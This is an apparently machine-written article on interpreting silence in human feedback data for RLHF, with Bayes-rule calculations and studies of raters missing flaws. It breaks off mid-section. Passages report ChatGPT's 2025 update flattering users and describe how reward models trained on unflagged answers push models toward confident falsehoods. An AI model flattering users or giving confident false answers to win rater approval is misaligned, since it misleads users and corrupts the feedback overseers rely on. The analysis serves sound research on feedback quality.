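# Interpreting silence in human feedback: what a missing complaint says when raters overlook flaws

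## What silence is and how to calculate what it says

Developers train language models partly on human judgements of their output. The judges may be paid raters, who follow written guidelines as they work through a queue of responses, or ordinary chatbot users, who can choose to press a button under an answer. Raters leave some of what they read unmarked, and users leave almost all of it unmarked. In the Meta AI chatbot, for example, users can press and hold a response to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the model's messages receive one.

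An unmarked response may be good, or it may contain a mistake that nobody spotted or that somebody spotted but did not report. A developer who wants to learn from unmarked responses usually can't tell which is true of a single response, but can use three rates to calculate how likely it is to be flawed, given the silence.

### The forms of silence

Silence is the absence of a complaint about a response that a rater or user had the chance to judge. A complaint is any explicit mark that the response is flawed. On a chat page, users are silent when they don't press thumbs-down. Raters using a checklist of flaws (factual error, ignored instruction, unsafe advice) are silent about each flaw they leave unchecked. Some projects ask raters to highlight the faulty passages of a text, and those raters are silent about every passage they don't highlight. A score without a comment can be a complaint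 or silence. Two stars out of five is a complaint that doesn't identify the flaw, while five stars is silence about every particular flaw the response might have.

People probably pay different amounts of attention before leaving these blanks. A rater who leaves "factual error" unticked has at least read those words, while a chatbot user who presses nothing may have skimmed two lines and closed the tab. Strictly, a response that nobody read falls outside the definition, because nobody had the chance to judge it, but an analyst can't tell from a log of button presses who read what. An analyst who can't remove the unread responses has to treat their flaws as unnoticed.

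Users often complain in their next message instead of pressing thumbs-down, and someone who counts only button presses would mistake these complaints for silence. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the opening one in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Negative feedback was frequent and praise was rare. Users complained by rephrasing their request, saying the answer was wrong (with or without a correction), or asking for something it had left out. The proportions are rough, because the sample is small and the researchers did the labelling themselves.

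### How silence enters training

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which developers train it to produce so that it predicts the judgements people gave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer has the language model write many responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often add a penalty to keep the language model from moving too far from where it started. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's reinforcement learning similarly, with several reward signals used at once, and reports that an April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

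Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The developer supplies pairs of responses to the same prompt and marks the better one in each pair. Training then raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. These comparisons can also hide flaws, since the better of two responses can still be bad.

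With both methods, somebody has to decide how to count an unmarked response. Suppose a developer has only thumbs-down data and fits a reward model to separate the responses that got a thumbs-down from those that did not. Every response without a thumbs-down then counts as an example of good work. If users don't flag confident false answers, the reward model will tend to score them well, and later training will push the language model towards giving them.

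### Noticing and reporting

Two things have to happen before a flaw turns into a complaint. Somebody has to notice the flaw, and then that person has to report it. The noticing rate is the probability that a rater sees a flaw that is there. The reporting rate is the probability that a rater who has seen a flaw records it. Their product is the sensitivity, d, the probability that a flawed response draws a complaint:

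d = noticing rate × reporting rate

A rater who notices 60% of flaws and reports half of those has a sensitivity of 0.3. Multiplying the two rates is exact even if noticing and reporting are not independent, because the reporting rate is measured only on flaws the rater noticed.

Sensitivity can't exceed the smaller of its two factors, the chance that a rater notices an error and the chance that they report it once noticed. Experts who notice 95% of errors and report one in twenty of those have a sensitivity just under 0.05. So do hurried raters who notice one error in twenty and report 95% of those. Both groups would file the same number of complaints, but they need different remedies. The experts need a reason to report or an easier way to do it, while the hurried raters need more time or more knowledge.

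*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models praise with a similar split. It writes implicit feedback, such as a user copying an answer, as Y = Y\* · T. Y\* is 1 if the user likes the response, T is 1 if the user is inclined to act, and the user copies the answer (Y = 1) only when both are 1. Three of the four possible groups leave no copy in the log: users who liked the answer but did nothing, users who disliked it but would have copied a better one, and users who disliked it and never copy anything. Wang and colleagues warn against treating a missing copy as dislike, since a person can read a useful answer without copying it. The same model can be applied to complaints if Y\* is 1 when the response is flawed and T is 1 when the rater would both notice a flaw and report it.

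Some complaints get lost after users make them. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick out the messages with feedback in their fully labelled conversations. With their best prompt, it caught 36% of them, and 61% of the messages it picked out were feedback. Anyone using such a detector would have to multiply the sensitivity among users by the share of feedback the detector catches. If it catches complaints at the same rate as feedback in general, a sensitivity of 0.3 among users falls to about 0.11 by the time the data reach the reward model.

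The false complaint rate, f, is the probability that a sound response draws a complaint. A rater may misread a correct answer or tick the wrong box, and a user may press thumbs-down because a correct answer was unwelcome. Counting rephrased requests as complaints also raises f, because some users rephrase a badly worded request after getting a reasonable answer.

### The formula

Write π for the flaw rate, the share of responses that are flawed, reported or not. A flawed response stays silent with probability 1 − d, so responses that are flawed and silent make up a share π(1 − d) of the whole. A sound response stays silent with probability 1 − f, so responses that are sound and silent make up (1 − π)(1 − f). Bayes' rule divides the flawed silent share by the whole silent share:

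P(flaw given silence) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Among 1,000 responses with a flaw rate of 0.2, 200 are flawed and 800 are sound. With a false complaint rate of 0.02, raters complain about 16 of the sound responses and leave 784 without a complaint, whatever the sensitivity, d. If d is 0.9, they also complain about 180 of the flawed responses and miss the other 20. That leaves 804 responses without a complaint, so the chance that one of them is flawed is 20/804, or about 2.5%. The table repeats the calculation for lower sensitivities.

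| Sensitivity d | Flawed and silent (of 200) | Sound and silent (of 800) | Likelihood ratio (1 − d)/(1 − f) | Chance that a silent response is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 784 | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 784 | 0.51 | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | 180 | 784 | 0.92 | 18.7% |
| 0.01 | 198 | 784 | 1.01 | 20.2% |

Before anyone looks at the feedback, the chance of a flaw is 20%. If raters are attentive and report what they see, silence lowers that chance to about 2.5%. Silence barely lowers it when raters report only 10% of flaws (a sensitivity of 0.1).

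The likelihood ratio in the fourth column is the chance of silence from a flawed response divided by the chance of silence from a sound one. In the example, the odds of a flaw start at 200 to 800, or 0.25, and silence multiplies them by the ratio. At d = 0.5, that gives 0.25 × 0.51 ≈ 0.128, which is a probability of 11.3%. The ratio doesn't depend on the flaw rate, so a reader who assumes a different flaw rate can use the same ratio.

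Silence is evidence of quality only when d exceeds f, which makes the ratio less than 1. When d equals f, silence is equally common after flawed and sound responses, so it carries no information. When d is smaller than f, silence counts slightly against the response, as in the last row of the table, where the chance of a flaw rises from 20% to 20.2%.

How much silence lowers the odds of a flaw depends on the gap between d and f. The ratio equals 1 − (d − f)/(1 − f). When both rates are small, this is roughly 1 − (d − f), which is very near 1. Whatever f is, silence cannot lower the odds of a flaw by more than the fraction d. If raters complain about one flawed response in ten, silence lowers the odds by at most a tenth, even if they never complain without cause.

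Sensitivity is probably rarely below the false complaint rate when averaged over all flaws, but it could plausibly be for a particular kind of flaw, such as flattery. After the April 2025 update, ChatGPT flattered its users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI later said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. If users complain less about flattery than about a sound but frank answer, then d is below f for flattery, and a run of responses without complaints should make a developer slightly more suspicious of flattery. The formula still works, but the developer has to apply it to flattery separately, using values of π, d and f for that flaw.

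Even within one kind of flaw, a single d averages over responses that may differ a lot in how likely they are to draw a complaint. Two assumptions in the literature, selected completely at random (SCAR) and selected at random (SAR), concern whether an analyst can ignore these differences.

Wang and colleagues use the same formula for the case with no false marks. When f is zero, the denominator is 1 − πd and the chance becomes π(1 − d)/(1 − πd). Apart from a small constant that keeps the arithmetic stable, this is how they compute the probability that a user who did not copy a response liked it. They replace π with an estimated chance that the user likes the response, and d with an estimated chance that a user who likes it will copy it. They estimate both separately for each response.

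### Why a complaint can be informative when silence is not

OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". That can be true even when the absence of a thumbs-down is almost no evidence either way, because the likelihood ratio for a complaint, d/f, can be large while the ratio for silence, (1 − d)/(1 − f), stays close to 1.

If users press a thumbs-down button after 5% of flawed responses and 0.1% of sound ones, and the flaw rate is again 20%, a press multiplies the odds of a flaw by 50 and raises its probability to about 93%. The absence of a press lowers the probability only to 19.2%. The drop is small because about 99% of responses draw no press, and the average probability across all responses must still be 20%. A developer who has checked that thumbs-downs are reliable has therefore learned little about the responses without one.

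Philosophers often discuss this problem using the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, analyzes the slogan in terms of probability. His central case is the fossil record, and he asks how much the failure to find a fossil of some intermediate form counts against common ancestry. By the reasoning above, that depends on how likely the find would have been if the form had existed. In rock that preserves almost nothing, finding no fossil is nearly as likely whether or not the form existed, so the ratio is close to 1. The slogan is often sound practical advice because the ratio is often close to 1, but it is false in most cases if taken literally, because the ratio is seldom exactly 1.

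Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the Probabilistic View, on which absence counts as evidence when finding evidence is highly expected. Scientists who study the deep past appeal to missing evidence even though they typically had no high expectation of finding any. He proposes that such appeals are warranted on practical grounds, because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses connected with the main one. The formula requires only that d exceed f, not the high expectation he objects to, and when d is low the effect is small but not zero. His practical point is still useful for feedback data, where the obvious auxiliary hypothesis is that raters would have complained if there had been something to complain about. A long silence is a good reason to test that hypothesis, but a developer still needs the formula's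 result to decide how to label a silent response in the meantime.

### Two shortcuts and what they assume

Few people want to run Bayes' rule over a feedback log, and there are two simple ways to avoid it.

Counting silence as approval sets the chance of a flaw in a silent response to zero. As long as some responses are flawed, the formula gives zero only at d = 1, which means that raters notice every flaw and report every flaw they notice. At lower values of d, the shortcut puts a fraction 1 − d of all the flaws into the training data as examples of good work. At d = 0.9, this mislabels 20 of the 804 silent responses, which many training sets could probably absorb. At d = 0.1, it mislabels 180 of 964, which is nine tenths of all the flaws.

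Discarding silent responses treats them as if they carried no information about quality, which is exactly true only when d = f. In that case the ratio for complaints, d/f, is also 1, so complaints carry no information either. Discarding silence is reasonable as an approximation when d is close to zero and f is much closer still, as with the imagined button above, because little information per response is lost. It still leaves a smaller and less balanced dataset. At d = 0.1 in the worked example, a developer who discards silence loses 964 responses and keeps 36, of which 20 are flawed and 16 are sound responses that drew a complaint anyway. Unless the developer also has thumbs-ups or some other explicit approval, the remaining data contain no example labelled good.

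The same choice arises in older work on training agents with human feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2011 method in which a human trainer gives a reward of +0.5 or −0.5 and the algorithm enters 0 when the trainer does nothing. It also describes a 2015 experiment in which researchers told trainers that the agent would take their silence as positive, or as negative. To perform well, the agent had to interpret silence the way the trainers had been told it would. So d depends partly on the instructions, and the same blank may need to be interpreted differently in two projects that look alike.

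When the feedback is praise, the counterpart of the approval shortcut is to count silence as disapproval. Han and colleagues did this with the hearts at Meta. They labelled a response 1 if it got a heart and 0 otherwise, and they defined 0 as negative feedback. But a missing heart is very weak evidence that a response is bad. Hearts appeared on only 0.1% of messages. Suppose half of all responses are good and every heart goes to a good one. A good response then has a 0.2% chance of getting a heart, and a missing heart lowers the chance that a response is good from 50% to 49.95%. To have enough hearts to learn from, Han and colleagues raised their share to 10% of a million training examples, which still leaves around 900,000 examples labelled 0.

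This procedure predicts hearts well. Across ten versions of the chat model, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues say they do not claim to optimise true user satisfaction. The procedure can undervalue good responses of a kind that people do not give hearts to. Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even an appropriate one, and the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally, so the team left the bias in this reward model and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

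Using the formula instead of either shortcut requires values for π, d and f, but a complaint log gives only the overall complaint rate, which equals πd + (1 − π)f. In the worked example with d = 0.1, that rate is 3.6%. The rate is also 3.6% if the model has flaws in only 2% of its responses, raters complain about 82% of the flawed ones, and f stays at 0.02. A silent response is flawed 18.7% of the time in the first case and about 0.4% of the time in the second. A developer who has only the complaint rate cannot tell the two cases apart.

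## How often raters fail to notice flaws, and which flaws they miss

To tell those two cases apart, a developer needs an estimate of sensitivity from outside the log, and the first factor in sensitivity is the noticing rate. Some researchers measure it by planting flaws in a text and counting how many readers find. Others have a second person check work that a reader has already checked, and count the flaws the first reader missed. In most of these studies, readers know they are supposed to write down every flaw they see, so their reporting rate is probably close to 1. The share of flaws they write down is strictly a measure of sensitivity, but with a reporting rate that high, it is also a fair estimate of the noticing rate.

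### Facts, summaries and translations

A fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind comes fairly close to ordinary rating work. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 crowd workers to check 1,918 sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini. Each worker saw the whole answer, could search the web, and judged whether one sentence was accurate. Individual workers agreed with trained fact-checkers' labels 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence agreed 80.6% of the time. In a later round, when the pool of workers had more practice, individual accuracy reached 82.7%.

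Accuracy combines missed flaws with false alarms, so it doesn't show how often workers notice flaws. If 30% of the sentences were false, workers could reach 75.1% accuracy by catching half of the false sentences and wrongly rejecting 14% of the true ones, or by catching 90% of the false ones and wrongly rejecting 31% of the true ones. The absence of a complaint would multiply the odds that a sentence is false by 0.58 in the first case and about 0.15 in the second. The workers also had an easier job than many raters, because they judged one sentence at a time, at about 25 an hour. A rater who has to judge a whole answer for tone, usefulness and accuracy is unlikely to spend more than two minutes on each sentence.

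Expert annotators also miss flaws in summaries. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two collections of machine-written news summaries that experts had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the source article. The researchers ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the summaries, and two of the researchers re-judged cases where the models and the labels conflicted. In the smaller collection, QAGS-C, the annotators had labelled about 113 of 235 summaries as faithful. At least one model flagged 17 of those 113, and the researchers judged 16 of the 17 to be unfaithful. By their standard, about 14% of the summaries the annotators had labelled faithful were flawed, even though three experts had voted on every sentence.

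The true figure could be higher than 14%, because nobody re-read the summaries that both models had passed, or lower, because the researchers saw the models' reasons before deciding and tended to side with whoever had found fault. In the larger collection, SummEval, they re-judged the first 100 conflicts and upheld 56 of 61 objections to summaries that the annotators had passed. The annotators' complaints were also unreliable. Across both collections, the researchers re-judged 40 summaries that the annotators had faulted and both models had cleared, and they cleared 27 of them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a similar search through summaries that people had already annotated. A model listed every inconsistency it could find, people removed the false alarms, and the remaining items included errors that the original annotators had missed.

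Raters disagree more when asked to mark the exact words that are wrong. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked similar numbers of errors in the same set of longer texts, 176 and 154, but often in different places. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical marks), ranged from about 0.11 to 0.34 across the texts and ways of counting. Low agreement doesn't prove that either person missed much, since some marks may be wrong. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) gives evidence of both wrong marks and missed errors. Its researchers judged only 45.3% of a sample of 108 human marks correct. The language-model marks they judged correct overlapped with human marks on only 24% of characters by a strict count and 51% by a lenient one.

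The best evidence on second looks comes from machine translation. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators who regularly annotate errors highlight each error they found in machine-translated news and grade its severity. The researchers then gave the marked-up translations to the same translator or a colleague, without saying whose marks they were, and let that person delete, change or add marks.

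| Languages | Who did the second pass | First-pass errors deleted | New errors added, per 100 first-pass errors | Share of final errors that the first pass had found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | Same translator | 10.9% | 30.1 | 75% |
| English–German | Same translator | 10.2% | 41.0 | 69% |
| Chinese–English | Colleague | 25.3% | 59.2 | 56% |
| English–German | Colleague | 20.9% | 54.6 | 59% |

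The last column is calculated from the two before it. For every 100 first-pass errors, a Chinese–English translator re-reading their own work kept or changed 89.1 and added 30.1, so the first pass had found 89.1 of the final 119.2. This result is approximate because the published percentages are averages over translators. It probably overstates the noticing rate, because the table omits errors that both passes missed. A colleague's additions may partly reflect a stricter taste, so the rows where translators re-read their own work measure oversight better. Still, most of the additions were probably real errors, because Riley and colleagues found that re-annotation brought separate groups of raters into closer agreement.

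### Planted problems in code and manuscripts

In one careful experiment, developers who reviewed code without help found a median of 50% of the problems that researchers had hidden in it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in twelve programs and collected reviews from 29 developers. The problems included duplicated code, comments that didn't match the code, and logic bugs such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. The researchers avoided very easy targets, such as bugs that crash the program.

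Developers' odds of finding a planted problem in a library of text functions more than 400 lines long were about an eighth of their odds in a shorter maze generator, after adjusting for the type of problem and the developer's experience. Length is a likely explanation, although the two programs also differ in other ways.

Figures from software testing are much lower. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants wrote unit tests, small checks that run parts of a program to see whether they behave correctly. The program had 38 known defects. Participants working by hand found 3.7 of them on average, about a tenth, and seven people found none. Thirty participants with help from a language model averaged 6.5 defects each and found 33 between them. If all the defects had been equally easy to find, thirty people working independently at that rate would most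 likely have found all 38. The five they all missed may belong to a shared blind spot, a kind of flaw that every rater in a pool misses, so adding raters does not reveal it.

The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, ran similar trials on its peer reviewers. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names or asking the reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

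Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, repeated the exercise with 607 reviewers and papers that each contained nine major and five minor errors. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors. Some reviewers then received training, but it had only a small effect. The overall averages on the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, because a reviewer who has found two fatal problems may see no point in listing a third.

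### Why people miss flaws

On their second pass, the same translators marked another 30 to 41 errors for every 100 they had marked the first time, which is good evidence that people often stop too soon. But raters given more time won't necessarily use it to find flaws. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each file. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants' eyes rested longer on the labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. The length of the jumps between resting points, which the researchers use as a measure of thoroughness, hardly changed. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score how many the participants found, so it's unclear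 whether the extra looking helped. A long task time may therefore not mean that a rater checked well.

Some flaws are hard to see without the right training, however long a person looks. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) includes a pretest in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification. Only the programmer spotted the SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database. All three objected to the planted ethical problem, a surveillance feature with a buried opt-out. Nobody clearly identified a contradiction between real-time and batch processing. The pretest illustrates the point, but three people are too few to establish a rate.

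According to earlier research summarized in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), people without programming training often can't reliably find errors in AI-written code, even after an explicit warning, and tend to assume that code is correct if it runs. Among people with training, further experience may matter less. Tufano and colleagues found no significant link between years of programming and finding the planted problems, though with only 72 reviews they could have missed one.

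Raters can miss errors they would otherwise find when the wording is confident and fluent. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by having language models write answers in more and less assertive styles. Crowd workers were less likely to identify factual errors in the more assertive answers. Because the researchers varied the style deliberately, their result is better evidence of cause and effect than an observation that people miss errors in polished text.

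In a later qualitative study, *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds, using 23 prompts in all. They tended to reward long answers and plentiful references, even when the references were outdated or off the subject. When an answer had gaps or contradictions, they often mentally repaired it or accepted speculation as helpful elaboration. One prompt asked about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Gemini correctly said the charter doesn't exist but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported this. In a plan for a trip to Japan in mid-May, LeChat recommended cherry-blossom festivals that would already be over. The evaluators rarely objected to misplaced material like this.

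This study is a poor basis for estimating how often raters in general miss errors, because the evaluators were researchers at one Portuguese university and belonged to the same team as the analysts who interpreted their judgements. They also reported an overwhelming mental load, so tiredness may explain some of the misses. The team didn't compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same error, so the study can't separate the effect of fluency from other factors. It does show that educated people who know the purpose of an evaluation can miss errors like these. The problem may also grow as models are trained, since researchers have measured a rise in evaluators' errors after RLHF.

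People can look straight at something and not notice it if their attention is on another task. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The last case also contained an inserted picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at its location.

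The radiologists were experts doing familiar work, so inexperience doesn't explain what they missed. They were looking for nodules. A rater whose guidelines cover tone and formatting might similarly read an invented citation in full without noticing it, although this extrapolates from images to text. If so, naming invented citations in the guidelines may help more than telling raters to be careful, because it makes looking for them part of the task.

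People miss a target more often when it is rare, even if they know to look for it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers got used to answering "no" and gave up the search sooner.

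If rating works similarly, raters will miss a larger share of a flaw's occurrences as a model improves and the flaw becomes rarer. Suppose a flaw occurs in 1% of responses, and raters report every instance they notice and never complain about a sound response. A developer who measured a 7% miss rate when the flaw was common would calculate that 0.07% of the responses that drew no complaint contain it. If the miss rate has since risen to 30%, the true figure is 0.3%, about four times as high. That difference could matter if the flaw is dangerous.

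### What happens when an AI system points out flaws

Several teams have tried to help raters notice more flaws by showing them critiques written by a language model. In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them.

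In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than people paid to review the code. Jain and colleagues later noted that people working with CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

More recent results are mixed, largely because a critique also changes where people look. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a review written by ChatGPT as a starting point. These reviews identified an average of 42% of the planted problems, and the developers kept most of the comments. Their final reviews covered a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as reviews written without help, because the developers concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had flagged and found hardly any other problems. Across all the reviews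 in each condition, unaided developers commented on 484 different lines of code, and developers with a ChatGPT review commented on 371. When the researchers supplied a review that listed every planted problem, developers usually included all of them in their final reviews.

So how often an assisted reviewer notices flaws depends heavily on what the critique covers. If all the raters read the same critique, they will tend to miss the same flaws, so hiring more raters makes up for inattention less than it would if they read independently.

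People can also trust a critique too much. Jain and colleagues gave workers several kinds of help in checking the 280 sentences their fact-checking model was least confident about. Showing only the search results and the evidence the model had selected raised workers' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Workers who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did well when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than workers with no help. In the later round, when the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

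Riley and colleagues tested over-reliance by adding false error marks to translations. Translators kept 12.8% of the false marks in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. A few people accounted for much of this, including one who kept 78.8%. Critiques can therefore raise the false complaint rate along with the noticing rate, so a developer needs to measure both before deciding the feedback has improved.

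A developer also can't assume that everything a critic adds is something people missed. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), 1,189 of 1,290 comments by ChatGPT matched nothing that human reviewers had written. The comparison did not establish how many of those comments described a real problem, and human reviewers may have seen some of the problems but thought them too trivial to mention.

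### From experiments to paid annotation

Raters can miss flaws that seem obvious to someone who already knows about them, and a gorilla in a lung scan is likewise obvious mainly to people who know it is there. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, the error that reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how patients were assigned to treatments that can undermine the whole comparison. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. A developer who already knows where a flaw is will tend to overestimate how likely a rater working through a queue is to notice it.

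An average over all flaws can also be badly misleading, so developers need a separate noticing rate for each kind of flaw. Suppose 80 responses break a formatting instruction and 20 cite a source that doesn't exist. Raters notice 90% of the formatting errors and 10% of the invented sources, so they notice 74 of the 100 flaws. A developer who applied that 74% rate to the invented sources would expect raters to miss about five, but they miss 18, which is most of the 26 flaws they miss overall.

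The rate at which raters notice flaws also depends on the task. The same person might catch an invented source when asked to verify one sentence and miss it when asked which of two essays reads better. A figure such as "raters notice 60% of factual errors" means little without the instructions, the time allowed and the raters' background. It also helps to know how common the errors were.

The rates above can't be applied directly to a commercial annotation project, and it's hard to say whether they would be too high or too low. Some features of the experiments probably make people look more observant than they would be at work. Participants usually know they are supposed to find problems, and planted flaws are often far more common than real ones, as with nine major errors in a single manuscript. Other features probably make people look less observant. Researchers tend to avoid flaws that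 are too easy to spot, and many participants are new to the task, whereas paid raters may have detailed guidelines and months of practice. The gain from 75.1% to 82.7% in Jain and colleagues' experiments suggests that practice can help quite a lot.

McAleese and colleagues ran critic models over ChatGPT training data that paid human raters had marked as flawless and identified hundreds of errors, mostly in tasks unrelated to code. We can't calculate how often raters miss flaws from this count without knowing how many responses were flawed, but it shows that professional raters do miss them.

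The broad patterns in these experiments seem more likely to hold for other projects than the exact percentages. It's reasonable to expect that a second look will turn up more errors and that a critique will draw attention to whatever it mentions. To find the noticing rate, a developer has to test the project's own raters on the kinds of flaw that matter to it, for instance by planting some. Ordinary chatbot users probably notice fewer flaws than the participants in these experiments did, unless they know the subject well, because nobody has asked them to look for any.

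## Why raters who see a flaw may not report it

A rater can notice a flaw and not report it. How often this happens depends on how much work a complaint takes, whether the rater thinks the flaw matters, and how the rater usually gives feedback. Dog training shows the effect of habit. Many dog trainers give treats and seldom punish, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong, whereas a dog whose trainer only ever scolds has probably done well if it hears nothing.

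### Four feedback habits

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) turned this idea into a probability model and tested it on people training a cartoon dog. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) added studies with paid workers.

In the model, an agent takes an action and a trainer judges whether it was right. The judgment is mistaken with probability ε. After judging an action right, the trainer stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise praises it. After judging an action wrong, the trainer stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise complains. Silence therefore means the trainer neither praised nor complained.

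A correct action can meet with silence in two ways. The trainer may judge it correctly and not bother to praise it, or mistake it for an error and not bother to complain. Adding the two probabilities, and doing the same for a wrong action, gives:

P(silence given a correct action) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence given a wrong action) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

For wrong actions, 1 − ε corresponds to the noticing rate and 1 − μ− to the reporting rate.

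Suppose a trainer rarely praises and usually complains, with μ+ = 0.9, μ− = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. The probability of silence is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 after a correct action and 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14 after a wrong one. Silence therefore multiplies the odds that the action was correct by about six. If the trainer instead usually praises and rarely complains, with μ+ and μ− swapped, the two probabilities also swap and silence divides the odds by about six.

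The table gives example values for four habits, all with ε = 0.05, and the number of training sessions in which Loftin and colleagues observed each habit.

| Habit | μ+ | μ− | Silence after a correct action | Silence after a wrong action | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 125 | 59 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 93 | 446 |
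| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3 | 10 |

The volunteers taught the dog to chase away rats that could come from twelve places around the screen. The volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Loftin and colleagues called a session reward-focused if the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and fewer than half of the wrong ones, and defined the other habits in the same way.

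Reading silence as approval suits trainers who mainly punish mistakes, a habit that appeared in only 6 of the 227 volunteer sessions. In 125 sessions, more than half, the trainer mostly praised good moves and let mistakes pass. Anyone who read silence as approval in those sessions would have mistaken most of the dog's errors for correct moves.

These proportions probably don't apply to paid annotation. The researchers recruited some volunteers from dog-training communities, where rewarding without punishing is common advice. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, were balanced in 446 of 519 sessions. But they earned a bonus if the agent learned the task, and they could watch it improve, so they had good reason to respond to every move. An annotator working through a queue of finished responses may never see what the feedback changes, and may have to explain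 each complaint in writing.

The paid sessions probably also understate how often workers give no feedback. Loftin and colleagues excluded sessions in which the agent got less than half of the task right, to remove people who did the minimum for their money. Those people may have been silent the most, and an annotation project can't always identify them.

Many annotation forms have only a complaint button, so μ+ is 1. If a reward-focused person with μ− = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 uses such a form, 99.5% of sound responses and 90.5% of flawed ones draw no complaint, so silence is very weak evidence that a response is good. If the form also had a praise button, the same person's silence would be strong evidence of a flaw. A developer who collects both praise and complaints should therefore record them together for each rater, because the absence of both may mean something quite different from praise.

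### Learning a trainer's habit

Loftin and colleagues used the model in two learning algorithms. The first, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), requires the designer to specify the trainer's habit in advance. For each situation, the algorithm starts by giving every action the same probability of being right. It takes the most probable action and observes the trainer's reaction. It then multiplies each action's probability by the chance of that reaction if that action were right, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

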